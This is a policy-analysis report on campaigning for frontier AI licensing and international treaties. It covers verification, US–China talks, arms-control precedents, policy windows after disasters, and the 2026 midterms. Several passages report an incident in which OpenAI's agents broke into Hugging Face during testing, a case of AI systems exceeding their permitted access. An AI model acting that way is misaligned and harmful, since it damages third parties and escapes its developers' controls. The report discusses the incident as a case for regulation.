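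Past treaties suggest that inspections matter a great deal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under a 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Russia later broke that treaty with a new missile, and the United States discovered the violation but couldn't make Russia comply. China allows regular inspections of its chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty, but has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal with the United States and Russia.

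Some advocates would rely less on inspectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a law requiring developers to post details of their training runs in a public database as they happen, according to Common Dreams. Academics and rival companies could check these details for problems. The database would help with monitoring developers who obey the law, but people running a secret project would not post to it. It would also reveal useful techniques to everyone who read it.

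Campaigners shouldn't promise that China can't cheat. They can more defensibly argue that inspectors could probably find a very large project, that a smaller one would take longer to find, and that the alternative is a race with no inspections. How convincing this is depends on what the listener thinks would happen if someone won that race. Someone who thinks one hidden project could dominate the world will want near-perfect inspections, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its AI will accept weaker ones.

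### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but these are much narrower than treaty negotiations. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said then that the two countries would write a protocol to keep the most capable models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session during trade negotiations in September, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

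After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced the "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The dialogue's name is less significant than it sounds. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it covered or what each side would share.

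In a speech on 10 November, quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared tests would be a step towards common standards, since a limit based on capability needs an agreed way to measure capability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US-China AI dialogue. There seems to be no public account of that session, or even confirmation that it took place. The two presidents expect to meet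 again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in the same article that for the channel to work, both governments must first make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident has to be before they tell each other. The 72-hour reports in the FRONTIER Act would meet the first requirement on the American side. An American campaign that can't get a treaty from this president can therefore still work on a law that a later treaty would need. It can also tell members who worry about China that the reports support a channel Trump himself set up.

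### What the non-proliferation treaty achieved

Advocates often propose an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its members promised not to spread nuclear weapons or, if they had none, not to acquire them. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the treaty began with five recognised nuclear powers and four more countries have since got the bomb. North Korea and Pakistan ignored the treaty. The paper credits American power with most of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies such as Japan and South Korea went without them because they expected the United States to defend them, and are reconsidering now that they are less sure.

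The count is slightly unfair, since Israel had probably built its first weapon before 1970. Scher and colleagues reply that the countries that acquired weapons either never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan) or left it (North Korea). President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. States that didn't want the bomb were more willing to sign, but the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that joining made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

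The treaty and American protection also worked together. In 1975 South Korea ratified the NPT under heavy pressure from the United States, which wanted it to drop a secret weapons programme. The treaty gave the Americans a specific demand to make and inspectors to verify compliance, and the alliance gave South Korea a reason to agree. It is hard to see what protection could serve the same purpose in an AI treaty, because the United States would have to reassure its main rival as well as its allies.

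Scher and colleagues concede that one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty that kept the number of nuclear powers to nine would have failed, so defending the NPT's record isn't enough for advocates. This is why the draft agreement is much harsher than the NPT towards countries that don't join, and would be much harder to negotiate.

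### Two bans without the great powers

Campaigners have twice pursued weapons bans without waiting for the great powers. Jody Williams and a coalition of charities began campaigning against anti-personnel landmines in 1992. Formal talks required consensus and stalled, so in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa in 14 months and sign a complete ban. The campaign against nuclear weapons took the same approach twenty years later, with majority voting at the United Nations so that no single state could block the text.

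| | Landmine ban | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 122 states signed in December 1997 | 122 states voted for the text in July 2017 |
| Members now | About 160 | About 75 |
| Stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear powers and every NATO member |
| Arms held by states outside | China reported cutting its stock from an estimated 110 million mines to under 5 million | No nuclear power disarmed; China went from about 270 warheads in 2017 to 600 in 2025 |
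| Other changes outside | Legal exports nearly ceased; the United States stopped making mines and used almost none for decades | Some investors dropped weapons makers; a few NATO members sent observers to meetings |

The landmine ban clearly affected governments that never joined, though it wasn't the only influence on them. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. The ban's effect has since weakened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and President Biden agreed to send American ones to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then left the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never been a member.

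The nuclear ban has changed much less. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. The United States took the treaty seriously enough to write to members in 2020 asking them to withdraw. So far the nuclear powers have given up nothing, though supporters expect the stigma to build over decades, and five years in force may be too short a test.

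Armies could manage without landmines, but the nuclear powers think their survival depends on nuclear weapons, and the United States and China treat frontier AI much more like nuclear weapons. Clearing minefields also protected a country's own farmers, whatever its neighbours did. But if Norway banned frontier training, Norwegians would be no safer from a model trained in California or Hangzhou.

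A few smaller countries have leverage that the earlier campaigners lacked. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies essential equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. If these three joined a treaty that let members sell only to monitored data centres, the great powers would find it harder to equip unmonitored ones. But all three rely on American protection, and until now the Dutch and the Japanese have used this leverage mostly at Washington's request and against China. A campaign for a treaty without the leading powers should lobby the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments before collecting signatures from countries that neither build frontier models nor supply those who do.

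### The Canadian statement

Canada is a natural place to try something like Axworthy's method again. ControlAI launched a campaign there with more than 30 MPs and senators, days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligence*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the Canadian government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, whereas its British statement asked for domestic regulation. Ronald Reagan liked to quote "trust but verify" to Gorbachev, so the phrase is a shrewd choice for winning over conservatives.

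An international demand suits legislators in a country like Canada because they can take a strong position without proposing to close anything in their own constituencies. Like the nuclear freeze, the demand also covers both rivals. The signatories include four Conservatives and three Liberals, among them the former ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025, so more than half of the "more than 30" probably came from his signature. His signature is more useful than most because it suggests that a whole party has taken a position, but the Bloc is in opposition and will never form a government.

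ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in a little over nine months. It has also started to reuse its Canadian campaign text for other countries. What appears to be a draft page for Germany mentions protecting Germans but then names Canada as the country that should negotiate. The mistake shows that campaigners can reuse an international demand in another country with few changes, but that someone should check each page for errors before a hostile journalist finds them.

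The government has moved in the same general direction without accepting the demand. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the September statement at the UN, which refers to verification and capability thresholds. He also wants a "technology stability board", modelled on the body that watches over the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, but it did not yet exist when Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* appeared. When a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots. Asked whether AI threatened human existence, he said, "We take all the risks seriously," as quoted in CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

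Carney's signature can't be credited to the legislators' statement, because nineteen other governments signed the same UN text, most of them without a comparable campaign at home, and the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed them all. The harder test is whether the legislators who signed the statement now ask for things that Canada can do alone. For example, they could press the government to appoint a negotiator, publish a draft treaty, or spend part of the $50 million it has given its AI Safety Institute on methods of checking how chips are used. Axworthy's invitation worked partly because it set a date, which the legislators' statement does not do.

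## Preparing for crises and elections

A licensing law and a treaty both look unlikely while governments hold their current views. Disasters and elections can change those views quickly, and a campaign can decide beforehand what to ask for. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which an event makes a previously blocked policy possible.

### When a disaster changes the law

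The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory in 1984. He thought a major change needs three things at once: officials who recognise a problem, a workable proposal, and politicians with the motive and power to adopt it. These usually develop separately. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) stresses that the proposal often has to exist before the crisis, because attention moves on faster than specialists can write a good policy. Most windows close before anyone uses them. A finished proposal may also keep a window open longer, since officials are more likely to stay interested in a problem they know how to solve.

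Thomas Birkland studied which disasters lead to policy change. He defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of worse to come, concentrated on some place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether it will change anything. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) describes how the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to much less change. The spill did visible damage, whereas the accident's effects were intangible and people already disagreed bitterly about nuclear power.

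A single event usually isn't enough to open a window for policy change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that these windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. It also gives the example of school shootings, which attract enormous attention but rarely lead to new laws, partly because each side fills the debate with its own explanation.

### What drug licensing gained and lost

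Two disasters helped make drug approval compulsory in the United States, and a bill was already before Congress when each one happened. USP, a body that sets standards for medicines, traces the first bill to 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that by 1937 supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled. That autumn a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug dissolved in an untested relative of antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

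President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938. The FDA's history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, records that the outcry both pushed the bill through and changed its drug provisions. The clause most like a licence, which required evidence of safety before sale, therefore seems to have come more from the disaster than from the original bill.

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill of the early 1960s was mainly about drug prices. It would have let competitors make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties, as MDedge describes. In June 1962 the Kennedy administration and the drug industry produced a version without the patent clauses. Kefauver protested, the administration dropped its support, and the bill seemed to have failed.

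In July he told the press about thalidomide, a pill that had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says he did so to revive the bill. Americans learned that a company awaiting approval had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. By October both chambers had passed a drug law unanimously.

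Kefauver's bill became law, but without most of his pricing measures. According to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. The new rules on drug trials addressed how thalidomide tablets had reached patients. The best-known clause, which required proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the 1938 law.

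A crisis can evidently help pass some clauses that it doesn't justify, but not necessarily the ones the industry most opposes, which in a licensing bill would be the power to refuse a license. A campaign should decide beforehand whether it would accept a bill without that power, as Kefauver accepted one without his patent reforms. These two cases are also famous because they succeeded, and people tend to forget the prepared bills that a disaster failed to revive.

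### The alarms of 2026

The year produced several possible windows for AI law.

| When | Event | Proposal ready | Who moved first | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability | S. 2938, on compulsory testing; voluntary testing agreements | Anthropic, then the White House | More voluntary agreements; a voluntary review scheme |
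| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan | House members of both parties | The FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts, neither passed |
| September | Coxon and Amodei warned about the pace of AI | A ban and pause, which Sanders and Casar then introduced | Company leaders | A voluntary accord; the ban still in committee |
| November | Democrats won Congress; towns voted on data centres | All these bills; local ballot texts | Residents' groups and members who already wanted a ban | Local restrictions; a House caucus on AI safety |

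In spring the alarm changed the administration's behaviour, after it had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes press reports on 4 May that the administration was considering having officials, including the intelligence agencies, review new models. The next day the government's AI testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not real oversight. S. 2938, which had sponsors from both parties, would have added consequences. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal to address it, but the president was unwilling to support the proposal.

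The July break-in met most of Birkland's conditions, since it was sudden, unusual and had an identifiable victim, but it left nothing like an oil-covered beach to photograph. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's incident report, the company traced it to its own agents on the 20th. Members introduced the two bills on the 23rd. The break-in can't have been the origin of the FRONTIER Act, because a bill like that takes more than a week to write and its sponsors had published a version of its safety rules in June. It may have hurried the bill or won it support. Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

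The September warnings also make it easy to confuse timing with cause. Alex Sobel introduced his British ban on the day Coxon resigned, so he must have prepared it earlier. Sanders and Casar introduced their bills less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and the essay may have helped the bills attract attention. The White House accord followed within days. Birkland (1998) observes in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that after events that draw attention to an issue, some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. A voluntary accord is a good way to contain an issue, whether or not its signatories intended that.

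Advocates caused hardly any of these alarms, but they influenced the response. Much of the FRONTIER Act's text came from state laws they had fought for, and ControlAI consulted on the Sanders bill. Without any campaign, Congress would probably still have considered bills on AI hacking after July, but it's much less likely that anyone would have proposed banning superintelligence.

The autumn's clearest opportunity was for controls on chip exports. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a Chinese asset had become close to Nvidia's chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, members of Congress then circulated text from four existing bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. The sponsors had their text, their leaders' support and a bill that Congress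 passes every year, whereas licensing advocates in July had only some of their text and neither of the other two.

### Election money

Two networks of super PACs, funds that can spend without limit but can't give money directly to candidates' campaigns, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

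| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |

We can learn little about voters from the win rates, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Both networks spent mostly in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

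The best test of the campaign spending was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where party loyalty couldn't decide the result. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost after Public First had spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future $8 million against him. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that being the industry's first target had initially helped him. The victory also hurt the industry, because OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to the network.

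In November, Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost her seat despite the industry's money. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building data centers and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had already said that the state would stop issuing permits. Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who had both written state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

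Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, so most of these victories can't be credited to AI. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, around four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). The Ohio and Texas contests were also about where companies put data centres, which is a different question from who may train a model.

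If a licensing campaign accepts help from Public First, opponents can accuse it of regulatory capture. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action had come from Anthropic, which would itself need a licence. The winning candidates also do not necessarily want licensing, and their public positions are a better guide to their votes than their donors are. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised federal transparency and technical standards after the election. Byron Donalds of Florida took help from the opposing group, Leading the Future, and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

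### Do votes about electricity bills support licensing?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a big factor in their vote, including 23% who called them crucial. This doesn't show that the issue was decisive, because voters can call any number of issues major. In the separate exit poll described by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

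NBC also asked for the most important issue facing the country, and 39% chose the economy. But Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) shows that the pollsters offered only six answers, none of which was AI, so the poll can't show how many voters would have put AI first.

The ballot measures gave a clearer result on a narrower question. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures, of which 40 went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) cites another tracker's count of 47. Margins were often huge, and Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts with about 80% of the vote. Piqua removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre.

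Most of these voters weren't asking for control of frontier models. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found people worried about electricity bills, noise and water. When researchers asked 1,000 Americans in August to explain their views of data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility costs and 13% distrust of AI or its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only the last group gave a reason licensing would address. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Ohio, told WOWO she doesn't oppose AI in general.

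The measures would barely slow frontier training either. With cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 20,000 H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they would reach the Sanders–Casar threshold in about two weeks:

10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 million seconds ≈ 14 days

A data centre just under Trenton's limit could therefore train a model that the bill would cover, and a company that wanted a bigger data centre could build it in another town.

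The two issues are still somewhat connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also oppose having a data centre nearby. The election results also gave politicians a reason to fear looking too friendly to the industry. But they can ease that fear with measures like December's permitting law, which answers part of the complaint about electricity costs without restricting any model. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, similarly argues that the backlash gives legislators leverage over siting, taxes and utilities but no consensus on banning frontier models.

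A campaign could test how far the support extends by polling voters in towns that passed a measure on whether the federal government should be able to refuse permission to train an AI model somewhere else. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the claim that voters want more control over the AI industry in their own area.

### Tying a licence to a share offering

Some opportunities to campaign for licensing come at known times. In October, an essay in Common Dreams proposed using Anthropic's planned public share offering, which might raise more than $100 billion. Under the proposal, the outgoing Congress would hold hearings and suspend share offerings by frontier developers. The new Congress would then pass a law within its first hundred days, by mid-April 2027, requiring a federal licence before any such offering. A licensed company would need independent evaluations, insurance,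 and contracts that could not prevent a regulator from pausing its work.

The argument for acting before the share sale is that the sale will create opponents. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Once pension funds own the shares, millions of households will lose money if a regulator slows the company down. The draft prospectus, which Reuters saw, also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the campaign could quote the company's own description of the problem. But lawyers include even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

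The essay cites laws that required railways and electric utilities to get approval before issuing securities. Those laws were mainly meant to stop monopolies from borrowing recklessly at their customers' expense. So they show that Congress can control share sales, but not that doing so is a good way to control a dangerous product. Under present law, the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

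A licence tied only to share sales would also miss any developer that raised its money privately. The essay's plan covers companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, by requiring licences for their frontier work too. That makes it an ordinary licensing bill with a useful deadline, and Trump can veto it like any other bill. The plan is more practical as a way to get hearings while investors and reporters are paying attention.

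### What to have ready

Kefauver's law passed about three months after he alerted the press, so a campaign should assume it will have weeks to agree on a text. It needs a full licensing bill and a version of a few pages that legislators could add to the defence bill or another must-pass bill. A state version is also worth writing. Each text should have a named person who updates its threshold and checks it against other pending bills.

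Sponsors should agree before a crisis to introduce the bill, and at least one should be a Republican on a committee that would handle it. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus intends to assess AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, so its members should already know which engineers to call. A campaign that first contacts these members during the emergency will be competing with lobbyists for the company involved.

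Journalists also need briefing before a crisis, because a reporter who first learns what a licence is on the night of a disaster will probably describe it badly. The campaign can explain the proposal, provide a list of independent experts, and say openly what licensing could not prevent.

It also needs rules for when to speak. Before claiming that a licence would have helped, staff could require a yes to each of these questions:

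1. Has someone outside the campaign confirmed the main facts?
2. Would the proposed licence have covered this system at this stage?
3. Could the regulator have known enough to refuse permission or set a condition that mattered?

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the second question matters, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing, not after a release. A licence covering tests with possible internet access might have helped, if inspectors had spotted the weakness in OpenAI's controls. A spokesperson who says simply that licensing would have stopped the attack is overclaiming, and an opponent who has read the bill will point this out.

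### Ways to waste the chance

A frightened legislature may pass a bad law. In 1991 the British parliament responded to a series of dog attacks by banning four types of dog, about two months after one of the worst attacks. The ban was easy to explain, but most bites come from other types of dog, and hospital admissions for dog bites have risen a great deal since. A rushed AI law could ban whatever kind of model was in the news. It could also make permanent the sort of discretion officials used over model releases in June 2026, without adding criteria for their decisions or a way to appeal them.

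Advocates may be too pleased with such a law to notice its faults. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. Before celebrating, a campaign should check whether the law gives officials a power they lacked and needed before the disaster.

A demand prepared long in advance can go out of date politically as well as in its thresholds. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, for example, so a group that attacks the July version in January may be arguing about clauses she has already dropped. Staff should review the demand's whole text every six months and withdraw it if they would no longer vote for it themselves.
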